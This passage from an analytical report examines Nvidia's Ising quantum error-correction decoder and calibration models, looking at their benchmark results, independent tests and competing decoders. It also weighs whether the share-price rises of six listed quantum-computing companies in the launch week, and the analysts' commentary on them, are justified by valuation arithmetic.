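| 31, 0.6% | 2.75 | 1.44 | 3.42 | 3.21 |

The two headline figures come from different models and code sizes. On its developer site, Nvidia attributes the 2.5-fold speedup to the Fast model at distance 13 and an error rate of 0.3%, where accuracy improved by a factor of only 1.11. The threefold accuracy gain is for the Accurate model at distance 31 and the same error rate. That figure is extrapolated, because logical errors are so rare at that setting that simulating enough of them would take too long.

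The 2.5-fold speedup seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where the Fast model slows decoding at the same distance and error rate. Run length probably explains the difference. The table's figures for distance 13 are for blocks of 13 rounds, but Nvidia's developer site reports a 2.25-fold speedup for the Accurate model over 104 rounds. PyMatching takes longer per round in a longer run, and the GPU can probably spread its fixed overhead over more rounds. The developer site also reports better accuracy at this setting than the paper does (1.53 against 1.32 for the Accurate model), possibly because the released version had further training.

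However, the last row beats both headline figures. The claims are therefore fair for very large codes on noisy hardware but overstated for smaller codes on better hardware.

Even with the speedup, the Accurate model took 2.33 microseconds per round in the 104-round test, too slow for a superconducting machine that completes a round every microsecond. Nvidia projects 0.11 microseconds per round for the Fast model with 13 GB300s working in parallel, but in the paper that figure covers only the network's share of the work.

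The headline comparisons all use uncorrelated PyMatching as the baseline. It treats the two kinds of check in a surface code separately, although some faults trigger both. Correlated PyMatching makes a second pass to account for these faults, which makes it more accurate but slower. At distance 13 and 0.3%, it needs 9.14 microseconds per round instead of 3.38. When Chamberland and colleagues put the same small networks in front of correlated PyMatching, the combination made more logical errors than correlated PyMatching alone. Only a network with 42.6 million parameters, over twenty times the size of the Accurate model, improved on correlated PyMatching, and only up to distance 13.

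A threefold gain in accuracy also saves fewer qubits than it might seem to. Chamberland and colleagues fit the logical error rate of uncorrelated PyMatching with the formula

*p*_L ≈ 0.01938 × *d* × (116.95 × *p*)^((*d*+1)/2)

where *p* is the physical error rate. At *p* = 0.3%, going from distance 29 to distance 31 cuts logical errors by a factor of about 2.7. Being three times more accurate is therefore worth slightly more than one step in distance. It would let a machine use 1,681 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 1,921, a saving of about an eighth.

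### Outside tests and later decoders

Ising did badly in its first independent test on hardware data. *A Sim-to-Real Study of Surface-Code Decoder Benchmarking* (Manor, Erhili and Jebbouri, 2026) ran both released models on public data from Willow, Google's 105-qubit superconducting processor. In 278 of 280 evaluations, another decoder was at least as fast and at least as accurate. At distance 7, the Fast model plus PyMatching made about seven times as many logical errors per round as PyMatching alone, and took 5.1 milliseconds per run, compared with 0.017 for PyMatching alone.

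This is only limited evidence against Ising. Manor and colleagues ran everything on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, so the timings are a poor guide to how Ising performs on the hardware it was designed for. Willow's checks also follow a different layout from the one Nvidia trained on, and the data had to go through a translation step. That step probably caused most of the poor results, since Ising did about as badly on simulated errors that went through it. The small codes can't fully explain the results, because in Nvidia's own simulations the Fast model improved accuracy by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 at distance 5. The test does show that a company can't count on the downloaded model working unless it retrains the network for its own machine, and Nvidia supplies free software for that.

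Other groups have since improved on the design. *QuantiSpect* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept Nvidia's open pipeline but used a network with about 2.7 times fewer parameters. In simulations, this network was as accurate as Nvidia's Accurate model at moderate and large distances. A deeper version, still smaller than Nvidia's model, raised the error threshold from 0.77% to 0.80%.

In November, Jin and colleagues introduced Rapids, a decoder that runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. At distance 19, a single AMD chip handles each round in under a microsecond and makes nearly ten times fewer logical errors than standard matching. The simulations used an error rate of 0.15%, so the results aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's. But a company that needed a fast decoder by late 2026 had options that didn't involve Nvidia's processors, and IonQ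 had announced its own decoder in September.

### How Ising Calibration works

To find the right length for a control pulse, an engineer applies pulses of increasing length to a qubit and plots how often the qubit ends up as 1. The plot should be a smooth wave, and the distance between its peaks gives the correct pulse length. If the wave is too faint or too fast, the engineer has to work out why and choose the next experiment. Each qubit needs dozens of such experiments. The settings drift over time, and changing one can make others wrong.

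Ising Calibration is a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. Nvidia made it by training an open general-purpose model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on calibration data. The model interprets the plot from each experiment but doesn't operate the machine. An AI agent uses the interpretation to decide which experiment to run next.

*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that Nvidia and several partners built to test Ising Calibration. It has 243 samples from 22 families of experiment, mainly on superconducting qubits and neutral atoms, with six questions about each sample. Ising Calibration averaged 74.7 out of 100, compared with 72.3 for the best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 55.5 for the Qwen model that Nvidia started from. The specialised training therefore raised a fairly small model's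 score by 19 points, but put it only 2.4 points ahead of the best large model.

| Question | Ising Calibration | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best score with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plot | 87.8 | 88.5 | – |
| Classify the outcome | 67.1 | 57.2 | – |
| Explain what it means | 64.7 | 61.1 | 84.7 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Judge whether the fitted curve is reliable | 90.5 | 84.4 | – |
| Extract the settings | 62.5 | 71.5 | 84.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
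| Diagnose the problem | 75.3 | 71.2 | 89.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Ising Calibration's lead looks less important given the scores in the last column. When Cao and colleagues showed the models labelled plots from the same kind of experiment, the best general models scored far higher than Ising Calibration did without such plots. A laboratory could give a general model similar help using records of its own past calibrations. Ising Calibration's more lasting advantage may be that a company can run it on its own computers and keep its data private.

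QCalEval tests whether a model can read plots, but it doesn't measure whether a processor works better afterwards. Nvidia's announcement cites no test for its claim that calibration time falls from days to hours. The best evidence that AI can speed up calibration comes from another system, described in *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits on a superconducting processor in 4.7 hours without help, four to five times faster than people working by hand. The result was slightly rougher than experts' work because the agent did not fine-tune each qubit's magnetic setting. The agent based its decisions on numerical fits rather than pictures of plots, so its success doesn't show that a model like Nvidia's is necessary.

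Smaller models soon came close to Nvidia's. *RiverONE* (Ma, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 1.9 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as Ising Calibration, achieved at least 95% of Ising Calibration's performance at reading plots.

### What each company's machine could gain

In its announcement, Nvidia lists IonQ among the organisations already using Ising Calibration, and Infleqtion as a user of both tools. It does not mention the other four listed companies, Rigetti, D-Wave, Quantum Computing Inc. and Xanadu, but they can also use Ising because Nvidia gives the models away.

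That also limits what any of the companies can earn from Ising. None of them sells it, so they can benefit only through lower costs or earlier products. IBM, Google and dozens of private companies can download the same files, which makes it hard for any one company to gain an advantage. Running the decoder at full speed also requires buying or renting Nvidia's processors.

**Infleqtion** is the clearest beneficiary. Neutral atoms are one of the two main types of hardware in QCalEval, and an Infleqtion researcher co-wrote the benchmark. The decoder's speed is less useful to the company because current neutral-atom machines take on the order of a millisecond per round of error correction, according to *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026). The slowest result in Nvidia's paper, for correlated PyMatching at distance 31 without a neural network, was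 0.27 milliseconds. A neutral-atom machine could therefore use the slower, more accurate decoder without falling behind.

**IonQ** is in a similar position. If trapped-ion gates are about 1,000 times slower than superconducting ones, as Rigetti says, a round should also take around a millisecond. IonQ's best gates fail only about once in 10,000 operations, which would leave few warnings for a network to remove. That leaves the calibration tool, which IonQ uses. Nvidia included trapped ions in the training data, but QCalEval concentrates on other hardware, so there is less evidence of how well the model reads IonQ's plots.

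**Rigetti** has the type of machine that suits Ising best. Its superconducting chips have short rounds, which make decoding speed critical, and both the training data and the benchmark cover superconducting qubits. But its current hardware isn't ready for the decoder. About 1% of its two-qubit gates fail, which is above the 0.7% threshold, so a larger surface code would raise the logical error rate. This comparison is rough because the threshold assumes other operations fail at similar rates. Size is a more basic limit, since a 108-qubit machine can fit at most a distance-7 code, which takes 97 qubits. Rigetti could use the calibration model now, and the work on the 112-qubit processor suggests that automation could save it considerable time.

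**Xanadu** will need a decoder to reach its goal of hundreds of logical qubits. Ising Decoding would probably need substantial changes before Xanadu could use it, because Nvidia's simulations leave out lost light, a major source of error in photonic machines. Nvidia also doesn't name photonic qubits among the types in its calibration data.

**D-Wave**'s annealers need calibration but no decoder, and Nvidia doesn't list annealing among the systems it trained on. The gate-model machines that D-Wave acquired in January could eventually use both tools. The 17-qubit system due later in the year has just enough qubits for a distance-3 code, the smallest that can correct an error.

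**Quantum Computing Inc.** has the least to gain from Ising because its Dirac computer has no logical qubits to protect or check measurements to decode. Tuning the computer's loop of light is also a different task from reading the plots in QCalEval.

### Relevance compared with the share gains

The ranking below lists the companies named as users first, then the rest by how well their machines suit the two tools. Infleqtion's place in the last column is provisional because its figure only goes up to Thursday afternoon.

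| Company | Named as a user of | Rank by relevance | Rank by rise in the week of the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infleqtion | Both models | 1 | 6 |
| IonQ | Calibration | 2 | 2 |
| Rigetti | Neither | 3 | 5 |
| Xanadu | Neither | 4 | 1 |
| D-Wave | Neither | 5 | 3 |
| Quantum Computing Inc. | Neither | 6 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.3, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Moving Rigetti to the top, on the grounds that its type of machine fits best, changes the correlation to −0.4. With only six companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test, so these figures can't show that relevance lowered returns. They also can't rule out a moderate positive link, particularly since thin trading probably exaggerated Xanadu's rise.

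Comparing companies in pairs is more informative, because some of these shares normally move almost together. Rigetti's technology could gain far more from Ising than Quantum Computing Inc.'s. Their daily returns had a correlation of 0.94 before the launch, so if the two shares are about equally volatile, their two-day returns would normally differ by around 2 percentage points. If investors had expected Ising to help Rigetti much more, even a 10-point premium would have stood out. Instead, Quantum Computing Inc. rose 3 points more than Rigetti over the two days, and their returns over the week were almost equal. The decoder is of no use to D-Wave's main product, yet D-Wave's shares rose almost 16 points more than Rigetti's over the two days.

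Only IonQ's rise fits the idea that relevance to Ising mattered, but IonQ also had good news of its own that Tuesday. Nvidia named IonQ, which had the largest two-day rise of the four companies that had been trading since the previous autumn. Infleqtion, which Nvidia named twice, rose the least of the six.

Buyers evidently did not choose companies by how much their machines could use Ising. The announcement could still have prompted the buying. An investor who took it as a sign that quantum computers would arrive sooner might have bought shares in all six companies, or whichever were easiest to trade, without checking which machines needed a decoder.

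## What analysts and company executives said

Most commentators who welcomed Ising saw it as good news for the whole sector, as did buyers of the shares. Analysts and journalists argued that it would bring useful quantum computers sooner and that Nvidia's involvement showed the field was serious. Sceptics replied that no company's revenue had changed and that Nvidia might keep most of the benefit. The analysts following IonQ did not change their price targets until early May, when first-quarter results were due, so there is little sign that they thought Ising had changed the company's value.

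### Earlier commercial use

Krish Sankar, an analyst at the broker TD Cowen, argued that Ising would speed up the commercialisation of quantum computing because its two models address problems that may have been holding the machines back. Suresh reported this on April 15 from MarketWatch's account of Sankar's note, and paraphrased him as calling Ising a critical catalyst. crypto.news (2026) put "critical catalyst" in quotation marks, but the words may not be Sankar's own.

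Calibration and decoding are real bottlenecks, but Sankar's argument needs an estimate of how much time Ising saves. If an investor discounts future profits by 15% a year, a plausible rate for a risky company, then receiving all of a company's profits *k* years sooner would raise its value today by a factor of 1.15ᵏ. One year would add 15% and two years 32%. The wider market's movement doesn't explain about 35 percentage points of IonQ's two-day rise. To justify that through earlier profits alone, Ising would have to bring them forward by a little over two years, though a better chance that the machines work at all could also justify part of it. Suresh reports no figure from Sankar for the time saved or the improved chance of success.

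Earlier in 2026, D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, told Sherwood News that the company was six to seven years from selling a large, fully error-corrected gate-model computer. In an interview published the day after Nvidia's announcement, he put gate-model machines five to seven years away (Velasquez, 2026, *D-Wave CEO says quantum computing is already past its ChatGPT moment*). The low end of his range had moved by a year at most, and part of that may reflect the few months between the two forecasts. His forecast does not support a gain of two years, though he is only one executive and has a reason to play down gate-model machines because D-Wave mainly sells annealers.

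Craig Ellis of B. Riley Securities was more cautious. He told MarketWatch that Ising's error-correction models could enable more advanced AI workloads and eventually become a big catalyst for adoption. He gave no date, so his prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong, and it gives little reason for a share to rise by a fifth in a day.

Ellis was also optimistic months before Ising launched. He raised his IonQ price target from $75 to $100 in September 2025, after the shares had gained 61% in seven days, according to StockStory's *Why IonQ (IONQ) Stock Is Trading Up Today* (2025). The shares were below $30 by April 13, 2026.

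Both men's comments had reached the press by early Wednesday afternoon. They can't have caused Tuesday's gains, but they could have added to Wednesday's if traders saw them that morning.

### Nvidia's endorsement

Other commentators focused more on who made the models than on what they do. Moadel (2026) wrote in *IonQ Rises 4%, D-Wave Surges 5%, Rigetti Gains 3%* that Ising's models "legitimize quantum computing as near-term commercial reality". Kumar argued more mildly that Nvidia is at the centre of the AI boom and that investors pay attention when it backs a technology. Both articles appeared on April 16, after most of the rise.

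Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the statement that investors could have acted on from the start. He said at the launch that AI was essential to making quantum computing practical and that Ising made AI the "control plane" of quantum machines, as quoted in Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Just Pulled Quantum Computing Into Nvidia's Orbit* (2026). His opinion had moved these shares before, in January 2025, when they fell sharply after he suggested that very useful quantum computers were 15 to 30 years away. His April 2026 statement gave no new date, however, and Kumar notes that Nvidia had already argued that quantum processors would be part of future computing. Ising was therefore further evidence of a commitment that investors knew about.

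Another weakness of the endorsement argument is that Nvidia's commitment to quantum computing doesn't mean particular companies will profit. InvestorPlace's *The Week Nvidia Saved Quantum Computing* lists Harvard, Fermilab, Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Santa Barbara, among the early users, and says these "are not toy installations". That is fair, but they are research institutions trying a free tool. Their interest doesn't show that businesses will soon pay for quantum computing, or that they will buy it from the six listed companies. Nvidia can do well in quantum computing even if all six fail, as long as someone else's machines need its processors.

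After prices rose, writers also offered other explanations. Moadel credited D-Wave's gain partly to a $20 million agreement with Florida Atlantic University and to its record cash as of the end of 2025. For Rigetti, he cited an $8.4 million order from an Indian government computing centre. Velasquez thought investors were beginning to price in D-Wave's commercial progress, but in the same article he described the market as still in "wait-and-see mode", although D-Wave's shares rose 22.6% that day. A week after the launch, Fortune reported in a headline that Xanadu's chief executive, Christian Weedbrook, had become a billionaire in days "thanks to Nvidia". These writers all knew the shares had already risen, so their agreement that something important had happened adds little evidence about the cause.

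### The S&P Global report

On April 16, Benzinga connected the rally to a "fresh" S&P Global report that presented 2026 as a breakout year. The report was at least a week old when Nvidia announced Ising. *Energy, compute and the quantum era* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dated it March 2026, and *S&P Analysts Report Quantum Computing Arriving Just as Energy Sector Prepares* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) covered it on April 7. There was no obvious reaction at the time; Rigetti's shares rose less than the Nasdaq between April 2 and April 10. The report therefore does little to explain a jump on April 14 and 15, except insofar as journalists brought it back to investors' attention.

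It is also more cautious than Benzinga's summary suggests. Brown and colleagues wrote it for energy companies deciding whether to prepare for quantum computing. Benzinga cited the $55 billion invested in quantum technology in 2025, a forecast that the industry's revenue would rise from $2.5 billion to nearly $9 billion in 2026, and a survey in which 76% of business respondents expected material value from quantum computing within five years. It left out the warning that quantum computing's influence will "unfold over years, not quarters". According to the online version from S&P Global Energy, large-scale deployment is still years away, and many suppliers plan to release fault-tolerant systems between 2028 and 2030.

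Benzinga's figures don't show that the listed companies will earn higher profits. Money that investors put into the industry isn't income from customers, and the businesses surveyed gave their expectations without committing to buy anything. The six companies' combined revenue in 2025 was only about 8% of the $2.5 billion, so most of any growth could go to others. IBM, which sells access to its own quantum computers, contributed one page of the report and told readers that there had "never been a better time to get started".

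### Unchanged revenue and high prices

Kumar mainly objected that the gains reflected optimism rather than any change in revenue or commercial readiness. Despite its enthusiastic headline, InvestorPlace agreed about revenue, writing that "Nvidia isn't writing checks to IonQ or D-Wave." It favored the shares because it expected more reliable hardware to bring real uses closer.

The objection is correct about April, but it doesn't settle whether the rise in the shares was justified. A share's value depends on all of the company's future profits, so news can raise it years before any revenue appears. Ising would raise it only if it made the company's machines noticeably better, customers paid more for the improvement, and the company kept some of that money when competitors had the same tool. InvestorPlace's argument addresses only the first of these conditions.

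In the same article, Kumar recommended buying IonQ and selling Rigetti to people excited by the news, reasoning that investors would favour the companies they considered most credible. Between the close on April 15 and the close on April 24, IonQ fell 1.3% and Rigetti 13.1%, so the pair of tips worked, though only over seven sessions. Kumar described the "key risk" of the Rigetti tip as a sharp fall in the share price, which is what someone selling the share would want to avoid.

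Another objection was that the shares were already too expensive. *Northland Crowns IonQ Best-in-Class Quantum Stock With a $55 Target* (Moadel, 2026) named IonQ's price of 130 times its sales as a risk. Most analysts did not think IonQ was overpriced before the launch. On April 13 it traded at $29.76, down 64% from its October record and below the lowest price target tracked by Stock Analysis, $35. The objection became stronger as the price rose. By April 17 IonQ stood at $46.09, above the targets of D.A. Davidson ($35), Morgan Stanley ($37) and JPMorgan ($42), which all rated the share neutral or the equivalent. A broker that still believed in a target well below the market price would normally recommend selling, but Stock Analysis counted no sell ratings on IonQ in April.

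### Competition with Nvidia

Some commentators expected Nvidia to keep much of the value. AllMind, a financial news site, said the rally was less about near-term quantum revenue than about Nvidia becoming the sector's operating-system layer. Velasquez suggested that Nvidia meant to own the software that controls quantum computers. Benzinga described much the same position, a "connective layer", as a reason for the shares to rise. But a supplier that controls an essential layer can charge the hardware makers for it and reduce their profits.

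Ising would give Nvidia the power of an operating system that nobody can replace only if hardware makers had no good alternative. In 2026 they had alternatives, because they could download and modify Ising for free and competing decoders were available. Nvidia is most likely to earn money from the processors that run Ising, which would add to hardware makers' costs but give Nvidia much less power.

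Baratz went further that week and warned Nvidia that D-Wave threatened it. Velasquez refers to his "shaking in my boots" rhetoric. Baratz made three more specific claims in support of D-Wave's machines:

- D-Wave's quantum computers had solved problems that "cannot be solved classically, full stop".
- A D-Wave system draws only about 10 kilowatts, for problems that might otherwise need a large data centre.
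- Annealing is ready for commercial use now, while gate-model machines still need error correction and many more qubits.

These claims don't suggest much of a threat to Nvidia. Its data-centre business depends on training and running AI models, while Velasquez lists workforce scheduling, cellular networks and pharmaceutical supply chains as uses for annealers. Companies also schedule staff and plan supply chains on ordinary computers, so these examples don't support the claim that annealers can solve problems that are impossible for ordinary computers. The power figure doesn't show which machine is more efficient either. A fair comparison would measure the energy each uses to reach an equally good answer to the same problem, with the conventional computer running the best available program. As for commercial readiness, D-Wave's total revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.8 million.

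Baratz's warning was also a defense of annealing, which Ising Decoding does not help, rather than a response to what Ising does. His remark that gate-model systems are "very error-prone" supports Nvidia's case for working on error correction.

### Price targets and estimates after the launch

Analysts who thought Ising had made these companies more valuable could have raised their price targets (estimates of what a share will be worth, usually in twelve months) or their forecasts of revenue and earnings. For IonQ, the list of changes on Stock Analysis up to April 28 shows only one after February 26, and that was a broker starting coverage. Neither TD Cowen nor B. Riley appears on the list.

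| Date in 2026 | Broker | IonQ target | Share price at the time | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Northland | $55 (new) | about $48 | Start of coverage |
| May 4 | Morgan Stanley | $37 to $47 | about $48 | Preview of first-quarter results |
| May 7 | Morgan Stanley | $47 to $48.50 | about $50 | After results |
| May 7 | Jefferies | $90 to $85 | about $50 | After results |
| May | JPMorgan | $42 to $50 | about $47 | After results |
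| June 22 | Northland | $55 to $70 | about $57 | – |

The changes come from Moadel's article on Northland, Moadel (2026), in *Morgan Stanley Lifts IonQ Price Target to $47*, Stock Alarm, MarketBeat's *IonQ (NYSE:IONQ) Price Target Raised to $50.00* and MarketBeat (2026) for June.

Northland's $55 target lowered the average. Stock Analysis gives an average target of $66.69 for 13 analysts. If the other 12 targets had not changed, their average was (13 × 66.69 − 55) / 12, or about $67.66.

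Morgan Stanley's target increase on May 4 looks more like an adjustment to the higher share price than a delayed response to the rally, though it is the most likely example of one. The old target was 24% above the share price on April 13, and the new one was 2% below the price on May 4. The broker kept its neutral rating. IonQ then reported record quarterly revenue of $64.7 million and raised its forecast for the year, which gave analysts a reason unrelated to Nvidia to change their targets. Jefferies lowered its target despite these results.

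Targets for Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT) moved even less. At the start of April, when the share price was $6.64, Stock Unlock listed an average target of $16.58. MarketBeat (2026) put the average at $17.50 on April 20, but the two services may count different analysts. MarketBeat's *Quantum Computing Inc. (NASDAQ:QUBT) Receives Average Rating of "Hold" from Analysts* still listed $17.50 in mid-May.

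In early April, the targets for both companies were so far above the market price that the shares could rise a lot without making the targets look out of date. That may explain why analysts did not revise them. But an analyst who keeps the same target after Ising has not changed their forecast of what the share will be worth in a year's time.

Revenue and earnings forecasts also changed mainly after companies reported results. On April 28, the average estimate of IonQ's 2026 revenue on Stock Analysis was $240.4 million, within the company's February forecast of $225 million to $245 million. A month later, after IonQ had raised its forecast, the average was $270 million, according to *Quantum computing stocks rise as US stakes $2B on sector build-out* (Ansari, 2026). For Rigetti, Moadel cited projected growth of 255% on April 16, while Ansari cited 241% in late May. These figures may come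 from different groups of analysts, but they don't suggest that forecasts for Rigetti rose after the launch.

Northland's analyst, Nehal Chokshi, started coverage of five quantum companies on April 20, the Monday after the launch. He rated IonQ, QUBT and Xanadu "outperform", and D-Wave and Rigetti "market perform", or roughly neutral. Moadel's account of his reasons doesn't mention Ising. Chokshi expected a market of $100 billion to $250 billion and thought the industry's technical risk was much lower than many investors assume, so he recommended spreading money across several companies. This works only if the investor's picks include the eventual winners, and IBM, Google or a private company could win instead. Quantum shares also move so closely together that holding five offers little protection if the sector falls.

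He rated QUBT favourably even though he expected it to lose money in both 2026 and 2027. Northland forecast a loss of $0.25 a share for 2026, slightly worse than the average forecast of a $0.23 loss, and a loss of $0.27 for 2027, according to MarketBeat. Its price target of $20 was more than double the market price. Northland raised its earnings estimates in May, after QUBT's results had beaten expectations, but left the target unchanged.

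### Interests of the people commenting

Many brokers that publish research also earn fees when companies sell new shares, and quantum companies have sold a great many. A 3% fee, for example, on the $1.5 billion that QUBT raised in 2025 would be $45 million. A broker hoping for such work has a reason to avoid harsh research. American rules require brokers to disclose their banking ties in research notes, but Suresh's summary of Sankar's and Ellis's comments includes no such disclosure, so its readers could not judge whether either firm had such ties.

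Analysts sometimes publish favourable research soon after a company sells shares. After IonQ raised $1 billion in July 2025, the broker Benchmark increased its price target from $50 to $55 and said the money would help the company commercialise its technology, according to Benzinga's *This Quantum Computing Stock Just Raised $1 Billion*. The timing doesn't show that Benchmark worked on the sale, and it is weak evidence of bias because more cash makes a company safer.

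Some commentators own the shares they write about. In June 2025 the market commentator Stephen Guilfoyle told readers he had bought more QUBT and D-Wave shares in the same week he published price targets for both, according to TheStreet's *Analyst sends bold message on quantum computing stocks after Nvidia CEO's pivot*. QUBT had just sold about 14 million shares at $14.25 each, and by April 13, 2026, its share price was 49% below that. The April articles by Benzinga, Suresh and Velasquez don't state whether their writers held any of the shares.

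Huang and Baratz have the plainest interests, since Nvidia sells the processors that run Ising and D-Wave sells annealers.

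## What the higher prices assumed about future revenue

Analysts hardly changed their forecasts of 2026 revenue after the launch, but most of these companies' value, apart from cash, depends on sales many years away. If the whole share price of Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT) depended on those sales, its 35.6% rise over the week of the launch would imply that investors expected them about two years sooner. But most of QUBT's share price was cash, whose value the launch didn't change. Excluding the cash, the rise implies that sales would come nearly nine years sooner, which Ising can't justify.

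### A payoff many years away

The simplest model treats a company as a single payoff *S* that arrives in *T* years. If investors want a return of *r* a year, the company is worth

*V* = *S* × e^(−*rT*)

today. Suppose they expect a company to be worth $10 billion in 12 years and want 15% a year. The formula gives $1.65 billion. If they then decide that the payoff will come in 10 years, the value rises to $2.23 billion, or by 35%. This year's sales don't appear in the formula at all.

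If only the payoff's arrival date changes, a price rise by a factor *g* means the payoff comes ln(*g*)/*r* years sooner, where *r* is the discount rate. For QUBT, *g* is 1.356 and its logarithm is 0.305, which gives 2.0 years at a rate of 15%. A lower rate gives a longer time, because each year saved is worth less to investors.

| Company | Rise in the week of the launch | Years sooner at 15% | Years sooner at 10% |
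|---|---|---|---|
| Xanadu | about 286% | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| IonQ | about 60% | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| D-Wave | 52.2% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| QUBT | 35.6% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Rigetti | 34.9% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

No investor can really have expected Xanadu's payoff to come nine years sooner. If investors had previously expected it in 2035, the new date would be 2026, three years before the earliest target date for Xanadu's machine with hundreds of logical qubits.

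A better chance of success would also raise the value, as an earlier date would. If the payoff arrives only with probability *p*, the value becomes *pS* × e^(−*rT*), and a 35.6% rise in value requires *p* to rise from 10% to 13.6%, or from 20% to 27%. These changes look modest, and nobody can measure *p* well enough to rule them out, so this explanation is easier to defend than an earlier date but much harder to test.

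The discount rate could have fallen instead. With a payoff ten years away, cutting *r* from 15% to 12% raises the value by 35%, even if expectations for quantum computing stay the same. The same cut adds only 9% to the value of a payoff three years away. This sensitivity is one reason shares in companies with distant profits tend to have high betas. The hopes of peace that lifted the whole market that week could have lowered the discount rate. Subtracting the market's contribution, using QUBT's estimated beta of 2.04, leaves 21.6 percentage points of the stock's gain for other causes, equivalent to the payoff arriving 1.3 years sooner at a discount rate of 15%.

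Ising could justify some of the price increase for a gate-model company. Bringing a payoff forward by six months would raise its value by about 8% at a 15% discount rate. A gain of two or three years is much harder to believe, because better decoding saves few qubits and the companies still have a lot of hardware to build. QUBT's main product doesn't need a decoder, so Ising gives little reason to change *T* or *p* for it.

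### Quantum Computing Inc. without its cash

On April 1, Stock Unlock listed QUBT at 0.93 times book value, the recorded value of what a company owns minus what it owes. Investors were paying 93 cents for each dollar of net assets, most of which was money that earlier investors had put in.

Quantum Computing Inc. (2026) reported about $1.4 billion in cash and investments on March 31, two weeks before the launch, and liabilities of $23.4 million. With 224.5 million shares, the week looks like this:

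| | April 10 | April 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $7.06 | $9.57 |
| Market capitalisation | $1,585 million | $2,148 million |
| Cash and investments, less liabilities | $1,377 million | $1,377 million |
| Everything else | $208 million | $771 million |

The market added about $563 million to the company's value, more than 800 times its 2025 revenue of $682,000. All of the increase is in the last row, the price of the business itself, which rose by a factor of 3.7. At a 15% discount rate, a rise that large would be justified if the payoff came 8.7 years sooner or, with the timing unchanged, if the chance of success rose from 10% to 37%.

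The factor of 3.7 is approximate because the company rounded its cash to the nearest $100 million, and that rounding alone means the factor could be anywhere between 3.2 and 4.6. Investors may also value a loss-making company's cash at less than its face value, since the company will probably spend it before it earns a profit. If they valued it at 80 cents on the dollar, the business was worth $488 million before the launch, and its value rose by a factor of 2.2, equivalent to five years. If the cash counts in full but the general market accounts for 14 points of the share's rise, as the estimated beta suggests, the remaining rise is still equivalent to about six and a half years. All of these increases are far more than Ising could justify.

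At $208 million, the business may have been underpriced on April 10. That was not much more than the $115 million QUBT had just paid for Luminar Semiconductor and NuCrypt, a small quantum communications company. A buyer could reasonably have thought the share a bargain at $7.06, but this was equally true the week before Nvidia's announcement.

In the second quarter, QUBT also earned $12.95 million in interest on its $1.32 billion of reserves, more than twice its revenue, according to Quantum Computing Report's *Quantum Computing Inc Reports Q2 2026 Financial Results*. On November 4, Equibles listed the share at $6.43 with 226.35 million shares outstanding, a market capitalisation of roughly $1.45 billion. Subtracting the June reserves leaves less than $200 million for the rest of the company, about the same as before the launch, although QUBT had bought another chip business since then.

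### Price-to-sales ratios

On April 20, IonQ traded at about 106 times its trailing sales, D-Wave at 283 times and Rigetti at 870 times. IonQ's multiple is below the 130 in Moadel's article on Northland, perhaps because the lower figure uses an average share count for 2025, when IonQ issued many new shares.

QUBT's price-to-sales ratio shows how misleading these numbers can be. Stock Unlock put it at 2,186 on April 1, and by April 20 it was about 3,200. On May 11 the company reported first-quarter revenue of $3.7 million, compared with $39,000 a year earlier. Quartr's *Quantum Computing (QUBT) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) attributes $3.5 million of that revenue to Luminar Semiconductor and NuCrypt, which QUBT had acquired before April but which the trailing sales figure didn't yet include. Using sales for the twelve months to March, the ratio on April 20 would have been about 510, or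 about 190 after also subtracting QUBT's cash from its market value.

The ratios are therefore a poor way to compare the companies. Rigetti's 2025 sales were unusually low, and one delivered machine could have halved its ratio of 870, so the figure doesn't show that its shares were eight times as overpriced as IonQ's. The ratios are more useful for working out how much a company would eventually have to sell to justify its share price.

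For example, suppose investors want 15% a year, compounded continuously, for ten years, and that by 2036 the companies trade at five times their sales. Each dollar investors pay for the business today must then grow to e^1.5, or $4.48, and a fifth of that must be annual revenue. The table applies this to April 20 prices after deducting each company's cash. It uses IonQ's cash at the end of 2025 and QUBT's at the end of March. For D-Wave and Rigetti, it uses the $588.4 million and $569 million reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Quantum Computing Stock Shock* (2026).

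| Company | 2025 revenue | Price of the business, without cash | Annual revenue needed by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | $130.0 million | $10.5 billion | $9.4 billion |
| D-Wave | $24.6 million | $6.4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Rigetti | $7.1 million | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| QUBT | $0.7 million | $0.8 billion | $0.7 billion |

Together the four would need about $21 billion a year, nearly 130 times their 2025 revenue. A higher assumed multiple would lower this estimate, so at ten times sales they would need half as much. The estimate also assumes that the companies never sell more shares. If they did, the same revenue would be divided among more owners, and the companies would need even more revenue to give today's investors their 15%.

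QUBT's market value rose by $563 million in the week of the launch, which corresponds to about $500 million more in annual revenue by 2036. That revenue increase is by far the smallest among the companies, but it is over 700 times QUBT's 2025 revenue.

### Forecasts of the whole market

Whether $21 billion is realistic depends on how large the market becomes. In its launch announcement, Nvidia cited a forecast from the analyst firm Resonance that the quantum computing market will be worth more than $11 billion in 2030. If the market then grew 30% a year, it would reach about $53 billion in 2036, and these four companies would need roughly two fifths of it.

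Nvidia said in its announcement that the growth Resonance forecasts is "highly dependent" on further progress in error correction and in building larger machines. The $11 billion forecast therefore already assumes that someone solves many of the problems Ising addresses. An investor who added a premium for better error correction to that forecast would be counting part of the same progress twice.

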